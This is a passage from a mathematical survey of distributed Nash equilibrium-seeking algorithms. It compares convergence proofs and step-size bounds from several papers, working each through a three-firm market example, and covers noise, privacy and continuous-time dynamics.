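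On the three firms' path, σ = 2/3. After the first round with α = 0.1, the firms held the estimates (1.2, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0.8), and their disagreement q was 1.43. The next averaging step reduced q to 0.68, well below the guaranteed bound of σq = 0.96, because these weights happen to remove all disagreement about firm 2's output in one round.

### Bounding one round

Let ẑ = Wz be the averaged state. The equilibrium state z* stays where it is under both averaging and the projected gradient step. Projection never increases distances, so

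‖z(k+1) − z*‖² ≤ ‖(ẑ − z*) − αRᵀ(**F**(ẑ) − **F**(z*))‖².

Now split both differences on the right. Write ẑ − z* = a + d, where a = z∥ − z* has length p and d is the remaining disagreement, of length at most σq. Split the change in the gradients in the same way, as g + h:

- g = **F**(z∥) − **F**(z*) is the change there would be if all players agreed on the mean. It equals F(z̄) − F(x*).
- h = **F**(ẑ) − **F**(z∥) is the extra change that disagreement causes.

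Since a and d are at right angles and Rᵀ preserves lengths, the right side multiplies out to

p² + ‖d‖² + α²‖g + h‖² − 2α(⟨Ra, g⟩ + ⟨Ra, h⟩ + ⟨Rd, g⟩ + ⟨Rd, h⟩).

The bounds also use ℓ, the Lipschitz constant of the extended pseudo-gradient, so ‖**F**(z) − **F**(w)‖ ≤ ℓ‖z − w‖. This constant always lies between μ and L. When decisions are single numbers and gradients are linear, ℓ is the largest Euclidean norm of any row of coefficients. Each firm's row contains one 3 and two 1s, so ℓ = √11 ≈ 3.32.

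| Term | Bound | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| ⟨Ra, g⟩ | at least μp²/N | Ra = z̄ − x*, and F is strongly monotone |
| ⟨Ra, h⟩ | at least −ℓp‖d‖/√N | Ra has length p/√N, and h has length at most ℓ‖d‖ |
| ⟨Rd, g⟩ | at least −Lp‖d‖/√N | g has length at most Lp/√N |
| ⟨Rd, h⟩ | at least −ℓ‖d‖² | R never lengthens a vector |
| ‖g + h‖² | at most (Lp/√N + ℓ‖d‖)² | The two length bounds above |

Only the first row helps convergence, and only that row uses strong monotonicity. Both sides of its inner product come from states on which all players agree, so the extended pseudo-gradient reduces to F. The proof therefore does not need Rᵀ**F** to be monotone. If a firm's wrong guesses push it away from the equilibrium, the effect appears in the three rows below. Each of those rows contains the factor ‖d‖, which averaging has just reduced.

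Replacing ‖d‖ by its upper limit σq gives

‖z(k+1) − z*‖² ≤ Ap² + 2Bpq + Cq²,

with

A = 1 − (2αμ − α²L²)/N,

B = σ(α(L + ℓ) + α²Lℓ)/√N,

C = σ²(1 + αℓ)².

These are the entries of the symmetric matrix M_α, whose rows are (A, B) and (B, C). If ρ is its largest eigenvalue, the right side is at most ρ(p² + q²) = ρ‖z(k) − z*‖². When ρ < 1, each round therefore multiplies the distance to the equilibrium by at most √ρ, from any starting point. This linear convergence covers both the actual decisions and the guesses, since z contains both.

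### Which step sizes work

When α = 0, the matrix has eigenvalues 1 and σ², because averaging shrinks disagreement but leaves the mean unchanged. As α increases from zero, A falls below 1 in proportion to α, while the coupling B raises the largest eigenvalue by roughly B²/(1 − σ²), which grows only with α². For small enough α, the decrease exceeds the increase and the largest eigenvalue is below 1, so there is always a constant step size that guarantees convergence.

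To find the limit, note that ρ is below one exactly when A < 1 and (1 − A)(1 − C) > B². Multiplying out and dividing by α/N turns this into a single condition:

0 < 2μ(1 − σ²) − α[L² + σ²(4μℓ + ℓ² + 2Lℓ)] − 2α²σ²ℓ²(μ + L).

Bianchi and Grammatico's explicit condition has the wrong sign on one L² term. For the three firms, their printed conditions would allow steps up to 0.044, although ρ already exceeds one at 0.038. The error does not affect their theorem, which uses M_α itself.

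The limit does not depend on the number of players, N, because 1 − A and B² are both proportional to 1/N. A gradient step moves the mean estimate only 1/N as far as it would with full information, and the interference between disagreement and the mean is reduced to the same extent. Bianchi and Grammatico present this as an advance, because earlier limits shrank to zero as the number of players grew.

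This holds only for fixed μ, L, ℓ and σ, but these constants usually change as a game grows. If N firms like the three here share one market, μ remains 2 but L is N + 2, and the condition requires α to be below 4/(N + 2)². With 20 firms, that limit is about 0.008 even on the best-connected network. If the network is a path, σ also approaches one as N grows, which lowers the limit further.

The convergence rate worsens as N grows, even when the four constants stay fixed. The largest eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix is at least as large as any diagonal entry, so ρ ≥ A. For every α, A is at least 1 − μ²/(NL²), and this lower bound tends to one as N grows.

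If every player averages equally with everyone else, σ = 0, so B and C vanish and the condition becomes α < 2μ/L², the same limit as for full-information gradient play. The gain per round is still only 1/N of the full-information gain, because the players average their own decisions along with their guesses.

### The numbers for the three firms

With μ = 2, L = 5, ℓ = √11 and σ = 2/3, the condition reads

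0 < 2.22 − 56.4α − 68.4α²,

which holds for steps up to about 0.0377. The smallest ρ is about 0.986, at a step of about 0.020. The distance to the equilibrium then falls by at least 0.7% per round, so the theorem guarantees that it halves within 98 rounds.

The firms' update is linear as long as all outputs stay positive, so its own eigenvalues give the actual long-run decay rate of the errors.

| Step α | ρ, the guaranteed factor on the squared distance | Actual long-run factor on the squared distance |
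|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.990 | 0.987 |
| 0.02 | 0.986 | 0.976 |
| 0.03 | 0.990 | 0.965 |
| 0.05 | 1.027 (no guarantee) | 0.946 |
| 0.10 | 1.261 (no guarantee) | 0.911 |

At the step size with the best guarantee, the bound is fairly accurate, as the distance actually halves about every 56 rounds. But the bound is a poor guide to which step to choose. The step of 0.1 used in the two rounds worked out earlier is outside the range the theorem covers, yet it converges much faster than any step inside that range. If outputs were not bounded below by zero, the method would converge for every step up to about 0.87. This exceeds the limit of 0.4 for full-information play in this game because averaging weakens each firm's gradient step.

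Much of the conservatism in these bounds comes from adding up the worst cases of all the cross terms, which can rarely occur together at a single state.

### An earlier analysis with much smaller steps

Tatarenko and Nedić (2019), in *Geometric Convergence of Distributed Gradient Play in Games with Unconstrained Action Sets*, had already tracked the mean and the disagreement for the side-by-side version, in which players evaluate their gradients before averaging. They wanted to avoid existing proofs that add a disagreement penalty to the gradient map, because these require players to tune a second parameter.

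Their first inequality bounds the new disagreement by σq plus α times the size of the gradients, with a further factor slightly below one. Without constraints, all gradients are zero at the equilibrium, so their size elsewhere is at most ℓ‖z − z*‖. This step fails when a constraint binds, because a gradient can then be non-zero at the equilibrium. For example, in the altered market where firm 3 shuts down, its gradient at the equilibrium is 1.5. Bianchi and Grammatico avoid the problem by comparing the whole projected update with the same update at the equilibrium.

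The other inequality bounds the new p² by

γ(p² + (2αℓ²/μ)q²), with γ = 1/(1 + αμ/N).

Together, the inequalities bound the next pair (p², q²) by a 2-by-2 matrix with positive entries times the current pair. If the matrix's largest eigenvalue is below one, both errors converge to zero geometrically. The resulting bound has a constant in front, so the total distance may rise in early rounds before it falls, whereas M_α gives a reduction in every round.

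For large N, Tatarenko and Nedić's step limit is approximately

μ³(1 − σ²) / (2N(N − 1)ℓ⁴(1 + σ²)),

which shrinks like 1/N². For the three firms their full formula gives 0.0021, about one eighteenth of the limit from M_α.

Most of this gap comes from one estimate near the end of their proof. They bound the largest eigenvalue by γ plus the square root of the product of the two off-diagonal entries. This ignores the difference between the diagonal entries, which limits how much the two errors can reinforce each other. Testing the determinant of the same matrix, as in the argument for M_α, would allow the firms steps up to about 0.021, and the limit would shrink roughly like 1/√N instead of 1/N². So the split into mean and disagreement was already enough to prove convergence with much larger steps, although not with a limit independent of N.

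### A market with 20 firms

Bianchi and Grammatico tested their algorithm on a larger version of the firms' problem, in which twenty firms choose a total of 32 quantities to sell across seven separate markets. Each firm has access to only some of the markets, and the price in each market falls linearly with the total supplied to it. Bianchi and Grammatico drew the production costs, demand lines and capacity limits at random.

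In a comparison on a fixed undirected network, the new algorithm was faster than three others: a gradient method from the disagreement-penalty family, an accelerated variant of it, and a method based on the alternating direction method of multipliers, which splits a joint problem into local ones linked by Lagrange multipliers. All four ran with parameters proven to guarantee convergence. The accelerated variant also needs two message exchanges and two projections per iteration.

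The comparison with Tatarenko and Nedić's method, where the permitted steps were 0.002 and 0.000004, used this same market without the capacity limits. Each firm's cost has a curvature between 30 and 38 in each of its own quantities, so a step of 0.002 moves a quantity 6 to 8% of the way to the firm's best response to its current estimates, while a step of 0.000004 moves it about 0.01% of the way.

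The older method also converged with a step size of 0.002, so the comparisons with the other three methods may likewise reflect differences between the proofs more than between the methods. Tuning the step sizes by trial and error might produce a different ranking.

### Noisy messages and gradients

Because the distance shrinks in every round, small errors cannot build up without limit. Suppose that noise shifts the updated state by at most e in each round, and write r for √ρ. Then

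‖z(k+1) − z*‖ ≤ r‖z(k) − z*‖ + e.

Applying this repeatedly gives

‖z(k) − z*‖ ≤ rᵏ‖z(0) − z*‖ + e/(1 − r).

The effect of the starting point fades, and the remaining error is proportional to the noise. If the noise dies out, the players still reach the equilibrium. Control theorists call this property input-to-state stability, and Bianchi and Grammatico point out that it covers noise in both the messages and the gradients.

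For the three firms with α = 0.02, the constant 1/(1 − r) is about 141, so persistent errors of size 0.001 per round could keep the state up to 0.14 away from the equilibrium. This worst case requires errors that keep pushing in the same direction. If the errors are independent with mean zero, their cross terms vanish on average, and the same contraction limits the root-mean-square distance to about 8.4 times the root-mean-square error per round.

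Shrinking the step size α loosens the error bound for noisy messages but not for noisy gradients. For small α, 1 − r is roughly αμ/N. A gradient error is multiplied by α before it enters the state, so α cancels when we divide by 1 − r, and the bound is about N/μ times the gradient error. A message error enters at nearly full size, so its bound is about N/(αμ) times the error, which grows as α shrinks. Averaging cannot remove noise from the mean of the estimates, so only the gradient steps can correct it.

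This matters when players add noise on purpose. A firm's messages may reveal its costs to outsiders or rivals, and random noise can hide them. In *Communication-efficient and Differentially-private Distributed Nash Equilibrium Seeking with Linear Convergence*, Chen, Huo and colleagues (2024) have each player add Laplace noise (random error with a sharply peaked distribution) to its estimates and compress the result before sending it. They require ε-differential privacy, which means that replacing one player's cost function may change the probability of any set of observed messages by at most a factor of e^ε, so a smaller ε gives more privacy.

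For unconstrained games, Chen and colleagues prove linear convergence to a neighbourhood of the equilibrium with a constant step size. They assume a weaker form of strong monotonicity that compares F(x) only with F at the equilibrium. Their bound on the mean squared error is inversely proportional to ε, so stronger privacy (a smaller ε) means a weaker accuracy guarantee. They note that an earlier approach by Wang and Başar combined privacy with exact convergence by using shrinking steps, but converged more slowly.

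Another way to recover accuracy is to weaken the interaction between players over time. *Differentially Private Distributed Nash Equilibrium Seeking over Time-Varying Digraphs* (2025) does this with a decreasing sequence of factors, for games in which costs depend on an aggregate of all decisions. Less of the noise gets through as the factors shrink, and the decisions converge to the equilibrium even though the noise never stops. The algorithm also adds momentum to speed up the gradient steps.

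Input-to-state stability offers little protection against deliberate lies. A bounded lie causes only a bounded error, but that error can be permanent, as in the earlier example where firm 1 always reports an output of 5. The filtering method of Gadjov and Pavel addresses such lies.

### Gradients from shuffled samples

Gradient errors also arise when a player's cost is an average over many scenarios and the full gradient takes too much computation to evaluate in each round. *Random Reshuffling-Based Distributed Nash Equilibrium Seeking* (Hu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studies games in which each player minimises the average of m sample costs. The usual method draws one sample at random for each step, with replacement, so some samples come up several times before others come up at all.

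Under random reshuffling, each player instead puts its samples in a new random order at the start of every epoch and goes through them once. In each of the m inner steps, the player:

1. computes the gradient of the next sample cost at its own estimate vector;
2. moves its decision by α against that gradient, without projecting;
3. corrects its guesses about the others using its neighbours' guesses and its neighbours' actual decisions.

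At the end of the epoch, the player projects its decision onto its decision set. If decisions and estimates stayed fixed during the epoch, the m sample gradients would add up to m times the full gradient, with no sampling noise. Because the decisions and estimates change, two errors remain: the drift of the decisions within the epoch and the gap between the players' estimates and the true decisions.

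Hu and colleagues assume that the decision sets are convex and compact, that every sample cost is smooth and convex in the player's own decision, that the averaged pseudo-gradient is strongly monotone, and that the network is undirected and connected. The sample gradients must also be Lipschitz in a region slightly larger than the decision sets, because unprojected decisions can temporarily leave those sets.

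Let Aₖ be the mean squared distance of the decisions from the equilibrium after k epochs, and Bₖ the mean squared gap between the estimates and the true decisions. For small constant steps, the proof arrives at

Bₖ₊₁ ≤ r′Bₖ + c₁α²,

Aₖ₊₁ ≤ (1 − mμα/2)Aₖ + c₂α³ + c₃αBₖ,

where r′ is below one and the constants c₁, c₂ and c₃ do not depend on α. The estimates settle to within order α² of the decisions in mean square. Inserting this into the second line gives linear convergence of the decisions to a neighbourhood whose mean squared size is also of order α². Halving the step therefore cuts the bound on the remaining squared error by a factor of four, but roughly doubles the number of epochs needed to get there. If the steps shrink so that their sum is infinite and the sum of their squares is finite, both errors go to zero.

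Unlike in M_α, the coupling runs in only one direction, because Aₖ does not appear in the bound for Bₖ₊₁. Hu and colleagues achieve this by bounding all gradients by a constant, both near the equilibrium and far from it. As a result, the bound leaves an error of order α² even with a single sample, when there would be no shuffling error and players with correct estimates would stay at the equilibrium. For larger m, part of this error is real, since individual sample gradients need not vanish at the equilibrium even when their average does.

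The factor 1 − mμα/2 also does not contain N, the number of players, because players do not average their own decisions and each gradient step applies to them in full. N still affects convergence through the largest permitted step and the constants.

Hu and colleagues tested the method on 20 regional operators that schedule electric-vehicle charging over 24 time slots, with 128 scenarios each and a ring network. After 1,500 epochs, the squared distance from the equilibrium, averaged over 30 runs, was about 2 × 10⁻⁸ with reshuffling and 5 × 10⁻⁵ when sampling with replacement, more than 2,000 times larger. Both methods used the same steps and the same number of messages. A fixed sample order did less well than reshuffling, so using every sample once per epoch does not explain the whole gain. But the players' estimates were less accurate with reshuffling, where their squared error was 7 × 10⁻⁴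 against 2 × 10⁻⁴. The method also needs a lot of communication, because neighbours exchange estimates at every inner step, or 192,000 times per run.

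## Proving convergence by adding a disagreement penalty to the gradient map

Another way to prove convergence is to add a term to the gradient map Rᵀ**F** that grows with the players' disagreement and makes up for the map's lost monotonicity. Existing theorems on variational inequalities then apply to the resulting map, so the proof doesn't have to track agreement and disagreement through each round, as the direct contraction proof does.

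### The augmented map

The added term comes from a penalty: half the sum, over all links, of the link's weight times the squared distance between the two neighbours' estimate vectors. The gradient of this penalty is Δz, where Δ is the graph Laplacian. Player i's part of Δz is the weighted sum of zᵢ − zⱼ over its neighbours j, which is zero if they all agree with it. The augmented map is

**F**ₐ(z) = cRᵀ**F**(z) + Δz,

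where c > 0 is the gradient weight.

In the earlier example of lost monotonicity, firm 1's own output rose by 1 and its estimate of firm 2's output fell by 4, which made the inner product −1. On the path 1–2–3 with unit link weights, the Laplacian adds 1² + 4² = 17. The total, 17 − c, is positive for any c below 17.

The penalty does not change the game's solutions. Tatarenko, Shi and Nedić prove in *Geometric Convergence of Gradient Play Algorithms for Distributed Nash Equilibrium Seeking* that the variational inequality for **F**ₐ, taken over all states whose actual decisions lie in Ω, is solved exactly by the states in which all players hold the same Nash equilibrium. In such a state Δz = 0, which leaves c times the game's own variational inequality.

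The converse holds because guesses about other players are unconstrained, so the corresponding entries of **F**ₐ must be zero at a solution. The gradient part is zero in those entries, so every guess equals the weighted average of the neighbours' guesses. By the earlier argument about the largest and smallest guess, all guesses about a player then equal its actual decision. The Laplacian term is therefore zero, so the players' common vector solves the game's variational inequality.

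This works for any positive c and needs no monotonicity. The size of c matters only for convergence.

### Restricted strong monotonicity

Let z* again be the state in which every player holds the equilibrium x*. The augmented map is restricted strongly monotone with constant m > 0 if

⟨**F**ₐ(z) − **F**ₐ(z*), z − z*⟩ ≥ m‖z − z*‖² for every state z.

Ordinary strong monotonicity requires this inequality between any two states. Here one of them is always the solution.

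On a fixed, connected, undirected network, a small enough c guarantees this property whenever F is strongly monotone. The proof below follows a lemma from Pavel (2018), in *Distributed GNE seeking under partial-decision information over networks*, where GNE stands for generalized Nash equilibrium, an equilibrium under shared constraints. As in the direct proof, p is the distance of the players' mean from the equilibrium, measured in the stacked space, and q is the size of their disagreement. The bounds on the four inner products from that proof give

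⟨**F**(z) − **F**(z*), R(z − z*)⟩ ≥ μp²/N − (L + ℓ)pq/√N − ℓq².

The Laplacian ignores the part on which all players agree. On the disagreement it contributes at least λ₂q², where λ₂ is its second-smallest eigenvalue, which is positive because the network is connected. Adding the two parts gives

⟨**F**ₐ(z) − **F**ₐ(z*), z − z*⟩ ≥ (cμ/N)p² − c(L + ℓ)pq/√N + (λ₂ − cℓ)q².

The right side is the quadratic form of the symmetric matrix M with rows

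(cμ/N, −c(L + ℓ)/(2√N)) and (−c(L + ℓ)/(2√N), λ₂ − cℓ).

Since p² + q² = ‖z − z*‖², we can take m to be the smallest eigenvalue of M. It is positive when the determinant and the first entry are, which reduces to 4μ(λ₂ − cℓ) > c(L + ℓ)², or

c < 4μλ₂ / ((L + ℓ)² + 4μℓ).

A small weight c works because the harmful cross term shrinks in proportion to c, while the penalty on disagreement stays the same size. The number of players, N, cancels from the upper limit on c but not from m, which is at most cμ/N.

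### GRANE as a projected gradient step

GRANE, short for "gradient play algorithm for determining a Nash equilibrium", applies the ordinary projected step to the augmented map:

z(k+1) = proj(z(k) − τ**F**ₐ(z(k))).

Each player moves its estimate vector part of the way towards its neighbours' vectors and takes a gradient step of size τc in its own decision.

The convergence proof is the full-information one with **F**ₐ in place of F. That proof compares each new state only with the solution, so restricted strong monotonicity is enough. If K is a Lipschitz constant of **F**ₐ, each round multiplies the squared distance to z* by at most 1 − 2τm + τ²K². The method therefore converges for any positive τ below 2m/K², and τ = m/K² gives the smallest guaranteed factor, 1 − m²/K². Tatarenko, Shi and Nedić show that K can be cℓ plus the largest eigenvalue of the Laplacian.

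Pavel reads this kind of iteration as an instance of forward-backward splitting, a general method for finding a zero of a sum of two operators. The variational inequality is equivalent to

0 ∈ **F**ₐ(z) + N(z),

where N(z) is the normal cone, the set of all vectors v with ⟨v, y − z⟩ ≤ 0 for every allowed state y. The forward step evaluates the first operator at the current state and moves to u = z − τ**F**ₐ(z). The backward step finds a state z′ for which u − z′ lies in N(z′). That is the defining condition of a projection, so z′ = proj(u). Pavel applies the same splitting to a larger system that also contains multipliers for shared constraints.

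### The guarantee for the three firms

On the path with unit link weights, the Laplacian has rows (1, −1, 0), (−1, 2, −1) and (0, −1, 1) and eigenvalues 0, 1 and 3. With μ = 2, L = 5, ℓ = √11 and λ₂ = 1, the gradient weight must stay below

8 / (69.17 + 26.53) ≈ 0.084.

At c = 0.04, M has diagonal entries 0.0267 and 0.867 and off-diagonal entries −0.096. Its smallest eigenvalue is m ≈ 0.0158. The Lipschitz constant is K = 0.04 × √11 + 3 ≈ 3.13, so τ must stay below 0.0032. The best guaranteed factor on the squared distance is

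1 − (0.0158/3.13)² ≈ 0.99997,

at τ ≈ 0.0016. This guarantees that the distance halves within about 54,000 rounds, compared with 98 for the direct contraction proof. Other choices of c barely help, as the best is near 0.043.

The published constants are looser still. Bianchi and Grammatico use ℓ in the Lipschitz constant where cℓ would suffice, which raises the figure to about 220,000 rounds. Tatarenko, Shi and Nedić prove restricted strong monotonicity by treating small and large disagreement as separate cases. Their suggested parameters would give the firms a weight of about 0.00036 and guarantee that the distance halves within about 860 million rounds.

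The eigenvalues of the firms' update again give the actual long-run decay:

| Step τ, with c = 0.04 | Guaranteed factor on the squared distance | Actual long-run factor | Actual rounds to halve the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0016 | 0.99997 | 0.99992 | 17,500 |
| 0.1 | none | 0.995 | 282 |
| 1/3 | none | 0.984 | 84 |
| 0.6 | none | 0.971 | 47 |

At the theorem's recommended step size, the iteration converges about three times as fast as the theorem guarantees. Most of the theorem's conservatism comes from its limit on the step size τ. The iteration converges for every τ up to about 0.65, which is 200 times the proven limit.

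The proof loses this factor when it combines m with K. The small constant m describes states where the firms nearly agree and only the weak gradient term pulls them towards the equilibrium. The large constant K comes mostly from the Laplacian's eigenvalue 3, which belongs to a pattern of disagreement where a large movement is harmless because it leads straight back towards agreement. No state combines the weakest pull with the largest movement, but the factor 1 − 2τm + τ²K² is calculated as if one did. The direct proof avoids this loss by first using averaging to reduce the disagreement and then bounding the gradient step.

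On this path graph, the Metropolis matrix is W = I − Δ/3, so in the row with τ = 1/3, GRANE is the same as the earlier algorithm that averages and computes gradients in parallel, with α = c/3 ≈ 0.013. Meeting the conditions of the augmented-map proof would make it about a hundred times slower.

Bianchi and Grammatico saw a similar gap in a simulated market with switching one-way links, where the method still converged with a step 1,000 times the theoretical value. This step limit also shrinks to zero as the number of players grows, because m is at most cμ/N.

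### What acceleration requires

The squared condition number (K/m)² determines GRANE's guaranteed speed. For the firms, K/m is about 198, so its square is about 39,000. In 2006, Yurii Nesterov and Laura Scrimali published a method for strongly monotone variational inequalities whose guarantee depends on K/m rather than its square. It bases each step on a weighted combination of all past gradients instead of just the latest one. Acc-GRANE applies this method to **F**ₐ.

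Its published guarantee requires ordinary strong monotonicity of **F**ₐ. To ensure this, Tatarenko, Shi and Nedić assume that

μ > 2√(N − 1) · L₋ᵢ for every player i,

where L₋ᵢ bounds how fast player i's gradient changes with the others' decisions. In effect, each player's own curvature must dominate its dependence on everyone else, and more so in larger games. Tatarenko and Nedić (2025), in *Fast Distributed Nash Equilibrium Seeking in Monotone Games*, call the games covered by such guarantees a restrictive subclass, and their newer algorithm works without the augmented map.

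The three firms fail the condition, since μ = 2 and the right side is 2√2 × √2 = 4, but the condition is sufficient, not necessary. The firms' gradients are linear, so **F**ₐ(z) − **F**ₐ(w) depends only on z − w, and an inequality that holds between every state and the solution also holds between any two states. Their augmented map is therefore strongly monotone for every c below 0.084. Acc-GRANE is guaranteed to halve the distance about every 276 rounds, up to a constant factor. Bianchi and Grammatico's market with 20 firms also has linear gradients, and they found numerically that its augmented map was strongly monotone.

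With nonlinear gradients the two properties can differ. Take two players with costs

J₁ = ½x₁² − 0.9 cos(x₁ + x₂) and J₂ = ½x₂² + 0.9 cos(x₁ + x₂).

Here F is strongly monotone with μ = 0.1, and the equilibrium is (0, 0). Suppose the two entries of player 1's estimate vector sum to π, the two entries of player 2's sum to 0, and all four entries then rise by the same small amount ε. Both players' gradients fall by about 0.8ε while their own decisions rise by ε, so the gradient part of the inner product is about −1.6cε². The Laplacian part is zero because the disagreement has not changed. Therefore no positive c makes this map monotone, though a small c makes it restricted strongly monotone.

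Tatarenko, Shi and Nedić regard Acc-GRANE as inapplicable to such games, but a bound on the distance to the equilibrium needs only the restricted property. The original proof bounds a merit function that compares the output with every allowed point, and this is where it uses strong monotonicity between arbitrary pairs. Suppose instead that we compare only with z*. After k rounds, the method has visited points y₀, …, yₖ with weights λ₀, …, λₖ, and it maximises

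Ψₖ(z) = Σₜ λₜ(⟨**F**ₐ(yₜ), yₜ − z⟩ − (m/2)‖z − yₜ‖²).

The Lipschitz condition and the choice of weights are enough to prove that the maximum of Ψₖ never rises from one round to the next. At z = z*, restricted strong monotonicity makes each bracketed term at least (m/2)‖yₜ − z*‖². The weighted sum of squared distances therefore stays bounded, while the sum of the weights grows by a factor of 1 + m/K per round. Dividing the first sum by the second shows that the method's output, the weighted average of the points, converges linearly to z*.

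### Other ready-made methods

Some standard methods can break down under restricted monotonicity. The proximal-point method looks for a zero of an operator B by moving from the current point w to a solution u of

u + B(u) = w.

If B is maximally monotone, as every continuous monotone map on the whole space is, then u + B(u) = w has exactly one solution u for every w. *Fast generalized Nash equilibrium seeking under partial-decision information* (Bianchi, Belgioioso and Grammatico, 2020) gives an example where B is not monotone and this property fails. Let B(u) = 9 − 2u for 3 ≤ u < 4 and B(u) = u everywhere else. The only zero of B is 0, and B is restricted strongly monotone because B(u) always has the same sign as u and is at least a quarter as large in absolute value. But the equation has two solutions for w = 5.5, namely 2.75 and 3.5, and none for w = 7.

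The method provably still works whenever each step has at least one solution, whichever solution it picks. Restricted monotonicity implies ⟨w − u, u − u*⟩ ≥ 0 for any zero u*, so the new point u is never farther from u* than the current point w. If the operator B is restricted strongly monotone with constant m, each step shrinks the distance by a factor of at least 1 + m. Because B is evaluated at u, the bound has no overshoot term and the step need not be small.

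Applied directly to the augmented map, the method would require all players to solve a joint problem in every round. Bianchi and colleagues avoid this by measuring distance in a weighted norm, chosen so that the joint problem splits into separate ones. In a game without shared constraints, each player then does two things in every round:

1. It averages its guesses about the others with its neighbours' guesses.
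2. It chooses the decision that minimises its own cost at these new guesses, plus quadratic penalties for moving away from its last decision and from its neighbours' guesses about it.

Each step has exactly one solution, and players need to exchange messages only once per round. They may also solve their minimisations approximately, as long as the errors have a finite sum.

For the three firms with c = 0.04 and a step parameter of 0.4, the largest eigenvalue of the weighting matrix is 2.5 + √2 ≈ 3.91, and the restricted monotonicity constant is 0.0158. The weighted distance then shrinks by a factor of at least 1 + 0.0158/3.91 ≈ 1.004 per round, so it halves within 172 rounds. GRANE's guarantee of 54,000 rounds uses the same monotonicity constant.

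The proximal method requires a minimisation in every round instead of a gradient and a projection. The firms' costs are quadratic, so their minimisation has a one-line formula, but other costs may require an inner loop. In Bianchi and colleagues' simulations, the proximal method still needed less total computation than projected-gradient methods because it took far fewer rounds.

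## Continuous-time dynamics and players with physical dynamics

In continuous time, decisions change gradually, so the convergence proofs are shorter because they don't have to rule out steps that overshoot. Continuous time also suits players such as vehicles, which cannot jump to a chosen position.

### The projected gradient flow

As the step size shrinks towards zero, full-information gradient play without constraints becomes the differential equation ẋ = −F(x), where the dot denotes the rate of change over time. With constraints, this velocity may point out of Ω, so the flow uses the nearest velocity that does not:

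ẋ = Π(x, −F(x)).

Π(x, v) is the projection of v onto the tangent cone of Ω at x, which contains the directions in which a point can move from x without leaving Ω, together with their limits. In the interior of Ω, every direction is allowed, so Π leaves v unchanged. At a flat boundary, Π removes any outward component of v. In the altered market where firm 3 shuts down, −F at the equilibrium is (0, 0, −1.5). Firm 3's output is already zero and cannot fall, so the projected velocity is zero and the market stays at rest.

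Equations of this kind are projected dynamical systems. The velocity can jump when the path reaches the boundary of Ω, so the standard existence theorems for differential equations do not apply. Bianchi and Grammatico (2019) recall in *Continuous-time fully distributed generalized Nash equilibrium seeking for multi-integrator agents* that if F is Lipschitz, there is still exactly one path from each starting point in Ω. It satisfies the equation at almost every time and never leaves Ω.

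The part of v that the projection removes lies in the normal cone at x, so its inner product with y − x is at most zero for every y in Ω. Setting v = −F(x) and y = x* gives

⟨x − x*, Π(x, −F(x))⟩ ≤ −⟨x − x*, F(x)⟩.

The projection therefore never slows the approach to the equilibrium. Now let V = ½‖x − x*‖². This is a Lyapunov function, a quantity that falls along every trajectory until it reaches zero at the equilibrium:

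V̇ = ⟨x − x*, ẋ⟩ ≤ −⟨x − x*, F(x)⟩ ≤ −⟨x − x*, F(x) − F(x*)⟩ ≤ −μ‖x − x*‖² = −2μV.

The second inequality follows from the variational inequality at x*, and the third from strong monotonicity. Hence ‖x(t) − x*‖ ≤ e^(−μt)‖x(0) − x*‖. For the three firms, with μ = 2, the distance at least halves every 0.35 time units.

Unlike the discrete-time bound, this rate does not contain L. The limit on step size applies again when a computer approximates the flow with finite steps.

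### Estimates and passivity

Under partial-decision information, each player evaluates its gradient at its own estimate vector, and a coupling term pulls that vector towards its neighbours' vectors. Without constraints, the joint flow is

ż = −Rᵀ**F**(z) − gΔz,

where Δ is the graph Laplacian and g > 0 is the coupling gain. With constraints, each player also projects the velocity of its own decision onto its tangent cone. GRANE takes finite steps along the same flow, with c = 1/g.

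Gadjov and Pavel (2017), in *A Passivity-Based Approach to Nash Equilibrium Seeking over Networks*, derived this flow with g = 1 from passivity, a control-theory concept that generalises energy balance. A system with input u and output y is passive if it has a stored quantity that never grows faster than ⟨y, u⟩. In incremental passivity, the same holds for the difference between any two trajectories. If each of two passive systems receives the other's output, with a minus sign in one direction, their ⟨y, u⟩ terms cancel, so the total stored quantity cannot grow.

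In this case, the first system is the players' gradient dynamics, ż = −Rᵀ**F**(z) + u, with output z. For two trajectories z and z′, the stored quantity ½‖z − z′‖² changes at the rate

−⟨R(z − z′), **F**(z) − **F**(z′)⟩ + ⟨z − z′, u − u′⟩.

If Rᵀ**F** is monotone, the first term is never positive and the dynamics are incrementally passive. The second system, the Laplacian, is passive because ⟨z, Δz⟩ ≥ 0, which suggests the feedback u = −Δz. Gadjov and Pavel prove in their first theorem that the dynamics converge on every connected network if Rᵀ**F** is monotone and F is strictly monotone.

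Rᵀ**F** is not monotone when the gradients are linear and depend on other players' decisions, as in the three-firm market. Gadjov and Pavel nevertheless apply the theorem to a market with 20 firms and a linear price. The simulated firms converged, even on a ring network, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

### How well connected the network must be

Gadjov and Pavel's second theorem drops the monotonicity of Rᵀ**F** and uses the Laplacian's surplus passivity to make up for the shortfall. It assumes that F is strongly monotone and that a single constant θ bounds both L and ℓ. Let r be the distance from the mean estimate vector to x*, and q the size of the disagreement. With V = ½‖z − z*‖² and g = 1, the four inner products from the discrete-time proof and the Laplacian term give

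V̇ ≤ −μr² + 2θrq − (λ₂ − θ)q².

The right side is negative whenever r and q are not both zero, provided that

λ₂ > θ²/μ + θ.

The second-smallest Laplacian eigenvalue λ₂ measures how well connected the network is, so games with stronger interactions need better-connected networks. The tangent-cone inequality extends the proof to constrained decisions.

For exponential convergence, Gadjov and Pavel require the stricter condition λ₂ > Nθ²/μ + θ. The extra N is unnecessary and comes from a missing factor of 1/√N in their cross term. Under the first condition, V̇ ≤ −m(r² + q²) for some m > 0. Since ‖z − z*‖² = Nr² + q², it follows that V̇ ≤ −(2m/N)V, which gives exponential convergence.

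The three firms have μ = 2 and θ = 5, so λ₂ would have to exceed 17.5, but it is 1 on the path and only 3 with all three links. Using L and ℓ separately, as Bianchi and Grammatico do, lowers the requirement to (L + ℓ)²/(4μ) + ℓ ≈ 12, which is still above 3. Yet the firms' flow converges on the path near the equilibrium for every positive g, as its eigenvalues show.

The dynamics can therefore converge even when the condition fails, but they do not always do so. Gadjov and Pavel simulated eight firms with a price of 600 minus the sum of squared outputs. The dynamics converged over a random network with λ₂ = 1.67 but not over a ring, where λ₂ is about 0.59.

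One remedy is a larger coupling gain, which replaces λ₂ by gλ₂ in the condition. On the firms' path, this has the following effect:

| Coupling gain g | Guaranteed decay rate of the distance | Actual long-run rate |
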